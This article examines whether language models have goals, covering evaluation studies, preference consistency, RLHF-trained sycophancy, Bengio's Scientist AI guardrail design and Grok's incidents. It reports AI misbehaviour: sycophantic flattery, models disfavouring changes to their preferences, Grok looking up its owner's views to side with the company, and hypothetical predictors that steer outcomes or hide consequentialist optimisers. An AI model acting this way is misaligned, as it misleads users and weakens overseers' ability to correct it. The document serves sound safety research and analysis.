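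This is a good reason not to treat a score as a complete description of a system's goals. But some of these questions have factual answers. If someone replaces the cheese with bread and the mouse still runs to it, the mouse wasn't after cheese alone. Different descriptions of a goal often lead to different predictions about what the system will do when circumstances change. Where they don't, the choice between them makes no difference to the system's behavior.

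### Tests on language models

A language model might fail at a task because it lacks the ability or because it doesn't use the ability it has. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two. They measured each model's skill at the parts of a task, calculated how well it would do on the whole task if it used that skill fully, and defined

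goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of skill − random result).

In one task, a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, using a measuring tool that gives slightly wrong readings. Suppose that two blocks picked at random make a 15 cm tower on average, that the model measures well enough to average 16.8 cm, and that its towers actually average 16.2 cm. The model improves on random choice by 1.2 cm when it could have improved by 1.8 cm, so its score is 1.2/1.8, or 0.67.

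Everitt and colleagues tested eight models in March and April 2025, all since superseded. Most did not fully use their abilities. Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was one step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but then measured each one only once. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped a little, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made it do worse. The experiments tested only goals given in the prompt, so they don't show whether a model has goals of its own.

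*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, a more recent study by Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), combines tests of behaviour with evidence from inside the model. In the tests, GPT-OSS-20B, a model whose weights OpenAI has published, had to find its way across grids with walls. The model made more mistakes on larger and more crowded grids, but rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the target in every run.

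The researchers then removed the door, which made the key useless. The model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves took it closer to the key. When there were two equally short routes, one of them with a useless key, it collected the key in 67% of runs. It reached the target in 71% of those runs, compared with 76% on the same grid without a key. A plausible explanation is that keys in games and stories usually open something, and the model has learned to continue accordingly. Someone who saw only its path might instead conclude that it wanted the key.

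Arghal and colleagues trained small programs called probes to read the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a prompt. The probes could recover a rough map with the approximate positions of the agent and the target, and could predict some of the model's upcoming moves. The model's actions were broadly consistent with this map. Its activations held more information about the layout and later moves before it wrote out its reasoning, and more about the next move afterwards.

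This is incomplete evidence for an intention, because a probe can find information that the model doesn't use. The target also came from the prompt, so the result fits the simulator account as well as any other. A model that follows instructions to reach a square can have a goal during the task and none once the prompt changes.

### Whether models have stable preferences

If a model had values of its own, one would expect it to rank outcomes consistently even when nobody had given it a task. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested 18 open models and 5 proprietary ones on 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". They repeatedly showed a model two outcomes, in both orders, and told it to answer only "A" or "B". They then fitted a utility model in which each outcome *x* has an average utility μ and a variance σ², and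 the probability of choosing *x* over *y* is

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ((μ*ₓ* − μ*ᵧ*) / √(σ*ₓ*² + σ*ᵧ*²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the averages differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose the better outcome 84% of the time.

Larger models fitted this pattern better. One sign of inconsistency is a cycle, in which a model prefers a kayak to a horse, a horse to a parrot and a parrot to a kayak. Random answers would produce a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three options. In the largest models, the probability of a cycle was below 1%. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

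Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have emerged in these models "in a meaningful sense", but consistent choices alone don't establish this. A program that always picked the option with more letters would also never prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Their checks rule out such a superficial rule, at least for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, whose rankings stayed similar across seven languages, different wordings, spelling mistakes, new labels for the options and long stretches of unrelated computer code. But a model would also pass all these checks if it consistently predicted what a typical helpful assistant would say.

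Another part of the study suggests that the preferences belong at least partly to a character. To compare the models' politics with those of politicians, the researchers had Llama 3.3 70B answer as various American politicians, and its answers divided clearly into left and right. So the same model can express opposing preferences depending on whom the prompt tells it to represent, and the preferences it expresses by default may be those of its default character.

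The best-known results concern what the study calls exchange rates. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, although the researchers note that such a model may deny any preference if someone asks it directly. They calculated the rates by fitting a curve to each country,

*U*(*N*) = *a* ln *N* + *b*,

where *N* is the number of lives. The rate depends heavily on *a*, which measures how much the model's utility rises with the number of lives. Suppose that two countries have the same *a* and that their *b* values differ by 0.46. If *a* is 1, one life in the favoured country is worth 1.6 in the other. If *a* is 0.2, it is worth 10. A model that responds only weakly to numbers can therefore produce a shocking exchange rate from a small difference between countries.

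In 2025 Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell found stated preferences much less stable. When they tested models' cultural values, the results varied greatly with the format of the questions. The two findings are compatible. A ranking of 500 outcomes can stay similar under rewording because most comparisons are easy, such as receiving a kayak versus an asteroid devastating the Earth. Rewording can still reverse close comparisons, and claims about whose life a model values more depend on those. A forced choice between "A" and "B" also has no option for rating two lives equally.

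Stated preferences are also weaker evidence than actions. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models gave lower rankings to futures in which their preferences had changed, but they say this doesn't show that the models actively resist such changes. They tested models that were current in early 2025, not today's systems.

### From predictor to assistant

GPT-4o and most other models that people talk to are assistants, which developers make by training a text predictor further. They usually start by training it on examples of good answers. In the next stage, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict which answer people will prefer. Developers then train the assistant to give answers that get higher rewards from this model.

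A text predictor gets a low loss for matching words that somebody has already written, whereas an assistant gets a high reward for answers that win a reader's approval. Bengio and colleagues warn that learning to imitate human text leads a model to imitate human drives, such as self-preservation, and that training on feedback then favours answers that steer people. They propose a model that explains why people wrote what they did, instead of imitating their text.

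A slight bias among the people who compare answers can become a strong habit in the assistant. Suppose that an assistant is equally likely to give a frank answer or a flattering one, and that people prefer the flattering one in 60% of comparisons. A standard reward model will give it a reward that is higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. Developers usually add a penalty, with some weight β, for moving away from the original predictor. In theory, the best solution then multiplies the original probability of each answer by a factor proportional to exp(reward/β). Flattery becomes 1.5^(1/β) times as likely as frankness:

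| Penalty weight β | Share of flattering answers after training |
|---|---|
| 1 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 69% |
| 0.1 | 98% |

With a weak penalty, the assistant flatters nearly everybody, even though four in ten of the comparisons favoured the frank answer.

Researchers use the term "sycophancy" for agreeing with the user rather than telling the truth. In 2023 Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found it in all five assistants they tested. They also found that people and reward models sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one, which supports the explanation above. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made it noticeably more flattering. The company later said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had probably weakened the signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

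Later that year Myra Cheng and colleagues found that eleven models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than human advisers did, including when users described deceiving or manipulating someone. In their experiments, people who received sycophantic answers rated them as better and were more willing to use the model again. Companies that train on user satisfaction therefore have a commercial reason to tolerate sycophancy. These figures describe models from 2025, most of which developers have since replaced.

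A sycophantic assistant may have approval as its goal, or it may only have learned a habit of agreeing. An assistant with the habit would keep agreeing even with a user who rewarded only criticism, while one with the goal would detect what pleased this user and become critical. Both would agree with the many users who like agreement, so measuring how often an assistant agrees can't distinguish the habit from the goal. A researcher would have to change what earns approval, without telling the assistant how to respond, and see whether its answers changed too.

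Developers can reduce the pressure to please by rewarding answers that have been checked and found correct. This works well for arithmetic and for computer programs that can be tested by running them. It is harder when a user asks whether to leave a job or how worried to be about a side effect, because the person grading the answers has to decide what makes an answer good. The developers' instructions to graders then influence what the assistant tells users.

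## Scientist AI: a predictor designed to have no goals

A language model first learns to imitate people and then, to become an assistant, learns to win their approval. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner at the University of Montreal, thinks unwanted goals can enter at both stages and wants to replace both. In February 2025 he and twelve colleagues proposed Scientist AI, a system that would try to explain its data, as a theoretical scientist does, without trying to change anything. He launched the non-profit LawZero later that year to build it. According to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*, he said one could imagine machines with no self and no goals, "just pure knowledge machines".

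In their March 2026 overview, Fornasiere and colleagues compare such a machine to the laws of physics. Gravity pulls an apple down the same way no matter who is asleep under the tree. They call affordances, goal-directedness and intelligence the three pillars of agency, and argue that a system missing any one of them is much less dangerous. An intelligent system with goals but no affordances can't affect the world, and one with many affordances but no goals has no reason to use them in any particular direction. LawZero wants Scientist AI to have as much intelligence as possible, few affordances and no goals. Its safety has to depend mostly on the absence of goals, because even a system that only outputs probabilities can affect the world, as the forecasts of a bank run did.

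### One claim from source to answer

Take an imaginary sleeping pill and the disputed claim that it impairs driving the next morning. The maker has denied this in a press release, forty websites have copied the release, and one sleep clinic has reported impaired drivers. (All the figures for this pill are invented.)

Before training starts, software rewrites each source as a statement that is true whether or not the pill impairs driving. The press release becomes "the maker stated on 3 March that the pill does not impair driving". LawZero calls this step contextualisation. Similarly, it is true that Ptolemy wrote that the Sun goes round the Earth, even though he was wrong. The software records something as a plain fact only if it is a direct measurement, the output of a computation or a proven statement. In the conference talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*,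 Bengio adds that even claims in scientific papers should be treated as things somebody said. So the clinic's log of each car's position on the road might count as fact, but its article about the log would not. The July 2026 paper by Bengio and colleagues lists what this software must achieve but gives no algorithm for it.

An ordinary text predictor trained on these 42 texts would continue "the pill" with a denial about 98% of the time, because 41 of them contain one. Scientist AI instead has to explain why each text exists. When a source makes a claim, the system must include the claim's truth as a possible cause of the text, and represent it as a hidden variable with its own probability.

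Suppose the system starts at even odds that the pill impairs driving. It has learned from other cases that a maker denies a problem with probability 0.95 if there is none and 0.8 if there is one. A clinic like this one reports a problem with probability 0.1 if there is none and 0.7 if there is one. If the two sources are independent once the truth is fixed, the posterior probability that the pill impairs driving is

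(0.5 × 0.8 × 0.7) / (0.5 × 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.95 × 0.1) = 0.85.

The denial is weak evidence, because the maker would probably have issued it even if it were false. The forty copies add no evidence if websites copy press releases whether or not they are true.

Bengio and colleagues expect hidden facts to become the system's main explanations because one fact can account for many texts. They present this as an assumption to test. It is most plausible where the data include many measurements. Where measurements are few, a mistake that everyone shares would explain the texts just as well as a fact would, so the system's answer would depend on its prior.

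The Predictor assigns the probabilities. It can answer immediately or use a second component, the Explainer, which suggests other hidden facts to consider. For this question the Explainer might suggest "the drug stays in the blood for more than eight hours". If the Predictor gives that a probability of 0.75, and gives impaired driving a probability of 0.95 if the suggestion is true and 0.55 if it is false, the weighted average is 0.75 × 0.95 + 0.25 × 0.55 = 0.85. The Explainer doesn't need to be trustworthy, because the Predictor checks each suggestion, but a misleading suggestion can still waste time or distract from a better one.

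Users can phrase a question in two ways. If they ask what a doctor would write about the pill, they get roughly what a language model would produce. If they ask whether it is true that the pill impairs driving, they should get a probability of 0.85. The second way works only if the system has learned to use "it is true that" the way people do, rather than to mean something like "most experts would agree that". Bengio said in the talk that he had arguments for why the meaning would not drift like this, but that he could not completely rule it out.

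### Training without regard to consequences

LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* explains that developers train a language model to predict the next word, but would train the Predictor to give calibrated probabilities that statements are true. The target is the ideal learner's posterior, which the Predictor can only approximate. Training must also be consequence-invariant, so developers couldn't favour one version of the Predictor for leading regulators to withdraw the pill, or even for reducing the number of patients who crashed.

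Bengio and colleagues also define this requirement mathematically. Because LawZero treats having a goal as preferring some outcomes to others, they imagine swapping each possible future with another that has the same past and prior probability. Training is consequence-invariant if it treats a predictor the same as its counterpart with the futures swapped. Training that favoured a predictor for bringing about one of two equally probable futures would fail this test, because swapping the futures would change which predictor it favoured.

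Bengio and colleagues give the example of a counter that moves one step left or right each turn. The predictor's published forecast that it will move right also sets the actual chance that it does, between 25% and 75%. A predictor that is unaffected by swapping left and right can't steer the counter to +10 from both sides, because the swap would turn this into steering towards −10. But it could steer the counter to 0, which the swap leaves unchanged. So the protection depends on which symmetries the world has. For an event such as a car crash, there would have to be equally probable alternatives that the system's language can describe, and they leave open whether such alternatives exist. They require only the training to be symmetric, since any real predictor will make some lopsided errors, and they acknowledge that the symmetry is difficult to check from outside.

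### The scaffold and the guardrail

Ordinary software, called the scaffold, controls which answers are released. It includes a guardrail that uses the Predictor to estimate the probability of a specified harm if the answer is released and if it is withheld. The guardrail converts both probabilities to log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), and withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds by a threshold α or more. With α = 0.7, it withholds any answer that roughly doubles the odds of harm or raises them further.

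Suppose the harm is a serious crash. A driver who asks about the pill gets the answer 0.85, because knowing it makes a crash less likely. Someone else asks how much of the pill would make a colleague drowsy at the wheel without his noticing. If answering would raise the chance of a crash from 1 in 1,000 to 3 in 1,000, the log-odds rise by 1.10 and the guardrail withholds the answer.

Using log-odds is a choice about which risks are acceptable. A rise from 50% to 66% adds only 0.66 to the log-odds, so the guardrail would allow it, although it adds 80 times as much to the chance of a crash. The rule also treats withholding an answer as safe. If the guardrail wrongly withholds the answer from the driver and he crashes, the rule doesn't count this as harm done by the system. Bengio and colleagues say that situations where withholding an answer is risky need a separate analysis, but medical questions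 often fall into this group.

The guardrail also relies on the Predictor to judge its own answers, so a single misunderstanding could affect both an answer and the estimate of its risk. *AI Safety* (2026) recommends adding checks that are at least partly independent of the Predictor.

### The safety bound

Most of the July 2026 paper is about whether training could produce a dangerous predictor by accident. A predictor counts as dangerous if using it behind the guardrail raises the log-odds of a specified harm over the whole period of use by more than a limit the designers set, compared with a system that never answers anything.

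Bengio and colleagues group all possible predictors into bands by their training loss, which measures how far they are from the ideal posterior. They then define two quantities. R_shell is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band when the network's numbers are still random, before training. C_bad is a limit on how many times larger training can make the share of dangerous predictors within a band. Their theorem is

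probability of getting a dangerous predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

Invented figures for three bands show how this works.

| Loss band | Dangerous predictors per million before training | After training | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 1 | 3 | 3 times |
| Medium | 4 | 8 | 2 times |
| Low | 1 | 5 | 5 times |

Here R_shell is 4 in a million and C_bad is 5, so the bound is 20 in a million. The true probability is at most 8 in a million, whichever band training ends in. The bound is higher because it combines the worst starting share with the worst increase, which come from different bands. The proof is one line of algebra, so the argument depends on whether R_shell and C_bad are small.

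The argument for a small R_shell is that serious harm requires many coordinated errors. In his talk, Bengio compared this to winning at Go by playing at random. If one move in a hundred is good and a player needs about a hundred good moves, the chance of winning is 0.01¹⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰. The paper applies the same reasoning to a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. To let the chatbot seriously harm 100 users over 100 critical messages each, the Predictor would have to underestimate the danger 10,000 times. If one predictor in a hundred made each error, and the errors were independent, the share of predictors that made all of them would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

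Bengio and colleagues say that this figure is only an illustration and that the theorem doesn't assume independence. Independence is unrealistic for a neural network, which uses the same numbers to answer every question. One bad rule, such as "friendly messages are harmless", could produce all 10,000 errors. Bengio and colleagues reply that such broad errors tend to increase the loss and so move a predictor into another band. But R_shell is set by the worst band, so dangerous predictors have to be rare in the new band too.

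This seems doubtful for some untrained predictors. A predictor that has learned nothing gives harm the same probability whether or not a message goes out, so the guardrail detects no increase and blocks nothing. If the chatbot tends to harm its users, most predictors in that band could be dangerous, which would make the bound useless. An appendix to the paper gives a better version, which treats each band separately. A bad band then matters only while training passes through it, and nobody needs to deploy the system at that point. That version still requires dangerous predictors to be rare in the band where training ends.

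The argument for a small C_bad is that training never favours or penalises a predictor for what its answers would cause. The Predictor does practise forecasting harm, but training scores it only on how close its forecasts are to the ideal posterior. Training could make dangerous predictors more common only if being dangerous correlated with something training does respond to. Accuracy is the most obvious candidate, and comparing predictors within a band removes it because their losses are similar. Other correlations may remain, and nobody has measured them. The theorem requires only that C_bad be finite, so it would hold even if C_bad were a trillion.

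| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| The ideal posterior is unaffected by relabelling equally probable futures | Proved from the definitions |
| The probability of a dangerous predictor is at most C_bad × R_shell | Proved, if C_bad is finite and training reaches only predictors that random starting numbers could have produced |
| R_shell is small | Argued informally |
| C_bad is small | Argued informally |
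| With enough computing power, the Predictor approaches the ideal posterior | Assumed |
| "It is true that" keeps its ordinary meaning | Assumed |
| The ideal posterior would itself be safe behind the guardrail | Assumed, and to be checked for each use |

LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), a statement announcing the paper, says that the chance of training a dangerous system is extremely small under clearly stated conditions, and that there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety. The first claim is weaker than it sounds, because one of the conditions is in effect that C_bad × R_shell is extremely small. The second has some support, since a predictor that matched the ideal posterior would be as safe as that posterior.

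### What the argument leaves out

The theorem covers only goals that arise within the Predictor. It doesn't cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse, hostile questions, or data chosen to cause harm. It also leaves out agents built on top of the Predictor and cases where several Predictors interact.

The theorem also measures danger by the ideal posterior, not by what actually happens. If nobody had recorded how women drive the morning after taking Ambien, even the ideal posterior might have put the risk of a crash too low, and a Predictor that agreed with it would still count as safe.

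To limit misuse, Fornasiere and colleagues suggest that members of the public should be able to ask only about facts, not about what agents would do. This would stop someone from asking what an expert chemist would do to make LSD. It would also rule out many harmless questions, such as whether patients will remember to take the pill before midnight.

No published test of a trained Scientist AI was known as of early October 2026, but Bengio and colleagues propose several. Researchers could check whether the Predictor gives consistent answers when a claim is paraphrased or translated, and whether it distinguishes "X is true" from "someone said X" in fields with few measurements. They could also train many predictors and search for dangerous ones in each loss band. Finding many would refute the claim that R_shell is small, but finding none would not prove it. The full design involves training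 the Predictor from scratch, though fine-tuning an existing language model on contextualised data could provide early evidence.

LawZero first wants to build something more modest, a guardrail that companies can attach to existing models, according to The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*. Bengio has said that a guardrail must be at least as smart as the system it monitors. That looks hard to achieve with LawZero's funding. According to an interview that Robert Wiblin recorded with him in April 2026, LawZero had raised about $35 million, and training a model as large as the leading ones would cost billions.

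### Whether goals could return

Fornasiere and colleagues say that a chess engine has a goal, because it prefers winning to losing, and that a classifier trained with log likelihood doesn't. But someone could train a classifier to estimate how likely each chess move is to lead to a win, and then play whichever move scores highest. Nothing inside the classifier changes when people start using its estimates to choose moves. One might conclude that predictors and agents differ only in how people use them.

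The test of changing the circumstances gives a different result. Suppose the player decides to play the lowest-scoring move instead. A system that had the goal of winning and could learn of the switch would start giving good moves low scores. The classifier would keep giving them high scores, and the player would lose. So the classifier has no goal, but the classifier combined with the rule "play the highest-scoring move" does. That goal comes from whoever wrote the rule. This supports LawZero's claim about where the goal is, but it doesn't make the combination safe. Someone could ask the Predictor which of a million plans is most likely to make a company dominant, and follow the answer. That plan might well involve hiding things from regulators, whether or not the Predictor had any goals.

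Another worry is that a good model of the world will include the Predictor itself. The Predictor could work out that people read its answers and that some answers would lead them to give it more computing power. Knowing this would give it a reason to choose those answers only if something in the system had the goal of getting more computing power. Bengio and colleagues accept that the Predictor can model itself, and even train it on questions about the effects of its own outputs. It has to treat each possible output as set from outside. If the scaffold is going to publish 85%, that may change the Predictor's forecast of next month's sales of the pill, but not its estimate of whether the pill impairs driving. The Predictor also keeps no memory from one question to the next, which would make a long scheme harder to carry out.

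A predictor designed to have no goals could still contain an internal optimiser. In the discussion of a LessWrong post, *Some reasons why a predictor wants to be a consequentialist*, a commenter objects that engineers normally make predictors by fitting a model to past observations, not by putting an agent in a box. Someone replies that the best-fitting model may itself be a consequentialist, a system that chooses actions for their expected results, because such systems are more general than collections of rules of thumb.

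Consequence-invariant training doesn't directly prevent this. Bengio and colleagues answer that a dangerous optimiser would have to show up in the Explainer's reasoning or consistently make false safety judgements, which would increase the loss. They concede that a network might have beliefs it can't put into words, so they rely on the bound instead. But if consequentialists are better predictors, they may be common among the most accurate ones, before or after training, and R_shell or C_bad could then be large. The argument assumes that an accurate predictor would be dangerous only by an unlikely accident, and the objection shows that this assumption might be wrong. It doesn't show that the design fails, because an internal search need not serve any aim in the world.

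LawZero itself plans to build agents. Bengio told Wiblin that the next step after the guardrail is an agent that uses the Predictor to estimate how likely each action is to achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal, and chooses actions based on those estimates. He expects to prove similar guarantees for this agent, using a modified form of training, but the July paper doesn't cover such agents.

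Honest predictions don't guarantee an honest agent. Suppose a health agency uses an agent that relies on the Predictor to reduce crashes among people who take the pill. The Predictor estimates 6 crashes per 10,000 patients with no warning, 4 with an accurate warning and 2 with an exaggerated one. All three estimates may be correct, but the agent will send the exaggerated warning unless someone has told it not to mislead people.

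### Choices that designers must supply

Even if the Predictor has no goals, people have to make several choices before it can answer anything.

| Choice | Example for the sleeping pill | Could facts settle it? |
|---|---|---|
| Prior | How likely the side effect is before any evidence | Partly: earlier data can help, but interpreting them takes an earlier prior |
| Dataset | Whether to include patients' private medical records | No: the records would improve accuracy, but patients have an interest in privacy |
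| Direct observations | Whether the clinic's log counts as fact | Partly: they show how often such logs are wrong, but not how often is too often |
| Harms | Only crashes, or also nights without sleep for people who avoid the pill | No |
| Guardrail threshold | Whether an answer may double the odds of a crash | No |
| Self-consistent forecast | Which of two forecasts of a panic about the pill to publish, if either would come true | No |

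The decision about direct observations matters because the ideal learner treats every record in its dataset as certain. If the clinic's simulator was faulty and the software recorded its readings as plain facts about how people drove, no later evidence could make the learner doubt them. Someone therefore has to decide when a record is reliable enough, which is Rudner's problem again. The software's cautious default reduces this risk, because a report that somebody said something is seldom wrong, but it leaves fewer plain facts from which the Predictor can learn what "true" means.

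LawZero has suggested two ways to choose between self-consistent forecasts. Fornasiere and colleagues proposed ignoring the consequences and picking, for example, the least certain forecast. In the July paper, the scaffold may pick the safer one. If the two forecasts of a panic were 5% and 50%, the first rule would choose 50%, the less certain of the two, and cause many more panics. Ignoring consequences keeps values out of the selection, but someone still has to decide that this justifies the extra panics.

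Bengio and colleagues say that the choice of harms affects only the guardrail and their analysis, but another of their requirements seems to contradict this. A minimum share of the training questions must be about the specified harm, so if the designers choose crashes, the Predictor gets more practice at forecasting crashes. This would make no difference to a Predictor with unlimited capacity, since the ideal answers stay the same. A real Predictor would become more accurate about crashes and perhaps less accurate about lost sleep. The choice of harm would therefore affect where the Predictor makes fewer mistakes, without biasing its answers in a particular direction.

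### Purely epistemic inputs

Bengio and colleagues require the prior and the dataset to be "purely epistemic inputs". This can be read to mean that nobody should choose them in order to steer what happens after deployment. Their safety argument depends on this condition, and developers can aim to meet it. On this reading, a developer would still meet the requirement after leaving out private medical records to protect patients, but not after filling the dataset with fake clinic reports to ruin a competitor.

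On a stricter reading, only facts and epistemic values may determine the prior and the dataset, and no real dataset would meet that standard. For example, a developer who protects patients' privacy when preparing the data does so for a moral reason. The prior is not fully neutral either. Bengio and colleagues suggest one that favours theories with short descriptions, but the length of a description depends on the language it is written in. They acknowledge that consequence-invariance makes the predictor neutral only to the extent that the prior is neutral.

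The framework does better with gaps that other people have left in the data. It includes variables that represent whether a statement ended up in the dataset, so the system can reason about why something is missing. If the maker ran five trials and published one, the Predictor could learn from other cases that unpublished trials tend to be unfavourable, and raise its estimate of the probability that the pill impairs driving. This works only if some record shows that the other trials took place, or if the system has learned how often makers hide trials.

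LawZero doesn't claim that its project is free of values. Fornasiere and colleagues say that human science is rightly shaped by the questions and interests of human life. They want a disinterested machine because they are not yet sure AI can handle the responsibility that comes with having interests.

### Moral claims as reports

Contextualisation turns "torture is wrong" into "this person said that torture is wrong". Bengio and colleagues point out that philosophers who disagree about whether moral claims can be true will still agree that the person said it. Contextualisation also turns "red is the best colour" into a report of what someone said. Bengio and colleagues add that if moral claims do have truth values, Scientist AI is not guaranteed to discover them.

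This works for the records but not for the hidden variables. When a source makes a claim, the Explainer must include the truth of the claim among the possible causes. So someone has to decide whether "torture is wrong" is a claim, like "the pill impairs driving", or the expression of an attitude, like a preference for red. Either choice takes a side in the dispute that the method was supposed to avoid. If they treat it as a claim, the Predictor will give it a probability based largely on what people have said. If they treat it as an attitude, the system can estimate who condemns torture but not whether torture is wrong.

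The second option is safer because, with the first, users might mistake a probability that reflects common opinion for a discovery about morality. But the second option also means that the system can't determine which harms its guardrail should prevent. When asked in the talk who decides what is right and wrong, Bengio said that society should, ideally through a democratic process.

Words that both describe and judge are harder to sort. Suppose the Predictor is nearly certain that the pill causes a crash in one user in 5,000, and someone asks whether it is safe. The pill is safe if the standard is fewer than one crash per 1,000 users, but not if it is fewer than one per 10,000. Bengio and colleagues want the Predictor to express unclear meaning as uncertainty, so it might answer 0.5. It would give the same answer if "safe" had only one meaning and the crash rate were unknown. More data would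 help if the crash rate were unknown, but when the meaning of "safe" is unclear, the user has to say how much risk is acceptable.

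## Grok and Grokipedia: products presented as truth-seeking

Scientist AI is still largely a design, but people already use two products whose maker says they pursue the truth. Elon Musk's company xAI makes Grok, a chatbot on the social network X, and Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia that Grok writes. In July 2025, Musk said that the next version of Grok would be "maximally truth-seeking", according to the fact-checking site PolitiFact. *What did Elon change?* (Triedman and Mantzarlis, 2025) quotes him as saying that Grokipedia's goal would be "the truth, the whole truth and nothing but the truth". Musk also expects a truth-seeking AI to spare humanity, but these products raise more ordinary questions, such as whether they are accurate and who decides what they include.

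### Grok's instructions

xAI's system prompts give the best public evidence of how it put the aim into practice. A system prompt is a set of instructions that a developer places ahead of the user's messages. It doesn't retrain the model, but it influences every answer.

In February 2025 an X user posted screenshots of instructions telling Grok 3 to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation", according to VentureBeat's *xAI’s new Grok 3 model criticized for blocking sources*. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, said that an employee had added the line without asking anyone. The instruction excluded sources because of what they concluded. If seven of ten reports on misinformation said Musk spread it, Grok would have had to answer from the other three, and careful reasoning could not have made up for the missing evidence.

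In May, Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the prompt and started to publish its prompts. One instructed Grok to be extremely sceptical, not to "blindly defer to mainstream authority or media", and to hold only to its "core beliefs of truth-seeking and neutrality". That wording singled out mainstream sources, whereas equal scepticism towards all sources would have favoured none.

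Musk complained that Grok was still "parroting legacy media", and on 4 July he announced that xAI had improved it significantly. PolitiFact reports that over that weekend xAI told Grok to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased" and to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". Within days Grok was posting antisemitic comments and invoking Hitler.

Newspapers may well be biased, but how much and in which direction are empirical questions that their past reporting can help answer. An instruction to assume that they are biased works like a prior set by hand. The line about political incorrectness is easier to defend. If training had made Grok avoid well-supported claims because they offend people, the line would help correct that. But a claim's offensiveness is not evidence that it is true, and a model might treat the line as a request for offensive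 claims.

The order of events doesn't prove that either instruction caused the posts. xAI blamed a different line, which described Grok as not afraid to offend politically correct people. The software developer Simon Willison pointed out that this line was missing from xAI's published prompt history. *GROK 4 NEW Jul 13 2025* (2025), a third party's copy of a later prompt, is more even-handed. It extends the suspicion of bias to X users and requires empirical evidence for politically incorrect claims.

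### Looking up the owner's opinion

Grok 4 came out on 9 July. Two days later, Willison described in *Grok* (2025) asking the model for a one-word answer on which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and Palestine. The model searched X for Musk's posts on the subject before answering. Other users saw it do the same for abortion and immigration, according to The Decoder's *Grok 4 is not officially instructed to follow Musk’s views* (2025).

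xAI gave its explanation on 15 July, in a statement that Willison (2025) reproduces. The model reasoned that as an AI it had no opinion. But it knew that xAI had made it, so it looked for what xAI or Musk had said in order "to align itself with the company". xAI added a comment to the prompt saying that this was not "the desired policy for a truth-seeking AI" and that it was working on a fix to the model itself. It later said that the searches had stopped, as The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk’s views* (2025) reports.

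A question about whom Grok supports may have no true answer, so an instruction to seek the truth gives little guidance. The model used its owner's opinion instead, apparently without anyone telling it to. According to xAI, Grok's goal was to agree with the company. Another possibility is that it was playing the part of a company spokesman. To test this, a researcher could tell the same model that another firm had made it. If it then looked up the views of that firm's founder, it was probably playing the part its prompt suggested and had no lasting aim of serving Musk.

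In November 2025 Grok praised Musk extravagantly, for example by ranking him as fitter than the basketball player LeBron James. Musk said that users had manipulated it with adversarial prompts. xAI has since replaced the models involved in all these incidents. Evaluations of Grok's politics have produced conflicting results. Vlahos, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia*, cite one that groups it with the left-leaning majority of chatbots and another in which it was the only right-leaning model among eight. For 2026, Grokipedia provides a much larger record of how Grok treats contested subjects.

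### How Grokipedia makes and corrects its entries

Grokipedia opened on 27 October 2025 with 885,279 entries. *Elon Musk’s Grokipedia is littered with mistakes* (Adair, 2026) reports that Musk said programmers had told Grok to go through Wikipedia's million most popular articles and "add, modify, and delete".

Triedman and Mantzarlis downloaded 883,858 of the entries within days and compared them with the Wikipedia articles of the same title. They cut each text into short overlapping pieces and used a small model to measure how similar the pieces were in meaning, on a scale where 1 is identical. About 56% of the entries carried a notice that Grok had adapted them from Wikipedia. Their average similarity was 0.90, compared with 0.77 for the rest. Some entries without the notice also contained copied passages, including one on an Indian power station that repeated Wikipedia's grammatical mistake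 "Commissioned on 1996".

Hadad, Loru and colleagues (2026), in *Wikipedia and Grokipedia*, found that Grok was more likely to rewrite Wikipedia articles with many references and those whose editors had recently been undoing one another's changes. They treated a missing notice as a sign of rewriting. Triedman and Mantzarlis found that the notice was missing from 93% of 2,056 entries on subjects that Wikipedia lists as controversial. Entries on science and sport were mostly close copies.

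Readers cannot change an entry themselves, but since version 0.2, released a few weeks after the launch, they can highlight a passage, propose a correction and add supporting sources (*Anyone can try to edit Grokipedia 0.2*, The Verge). Grok then accepts or rejects the proposal. DiResta and Robertson (2026) examined 225,496 proposals on 34,519 pages in *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone*. They found that Grok typically took about three minutes to decide in the first months and had approved 76.5% of the factual corrections. Grok's own automated accounts had made 57.8% of all the proposals, so Grok was mostly reviewing its own work.

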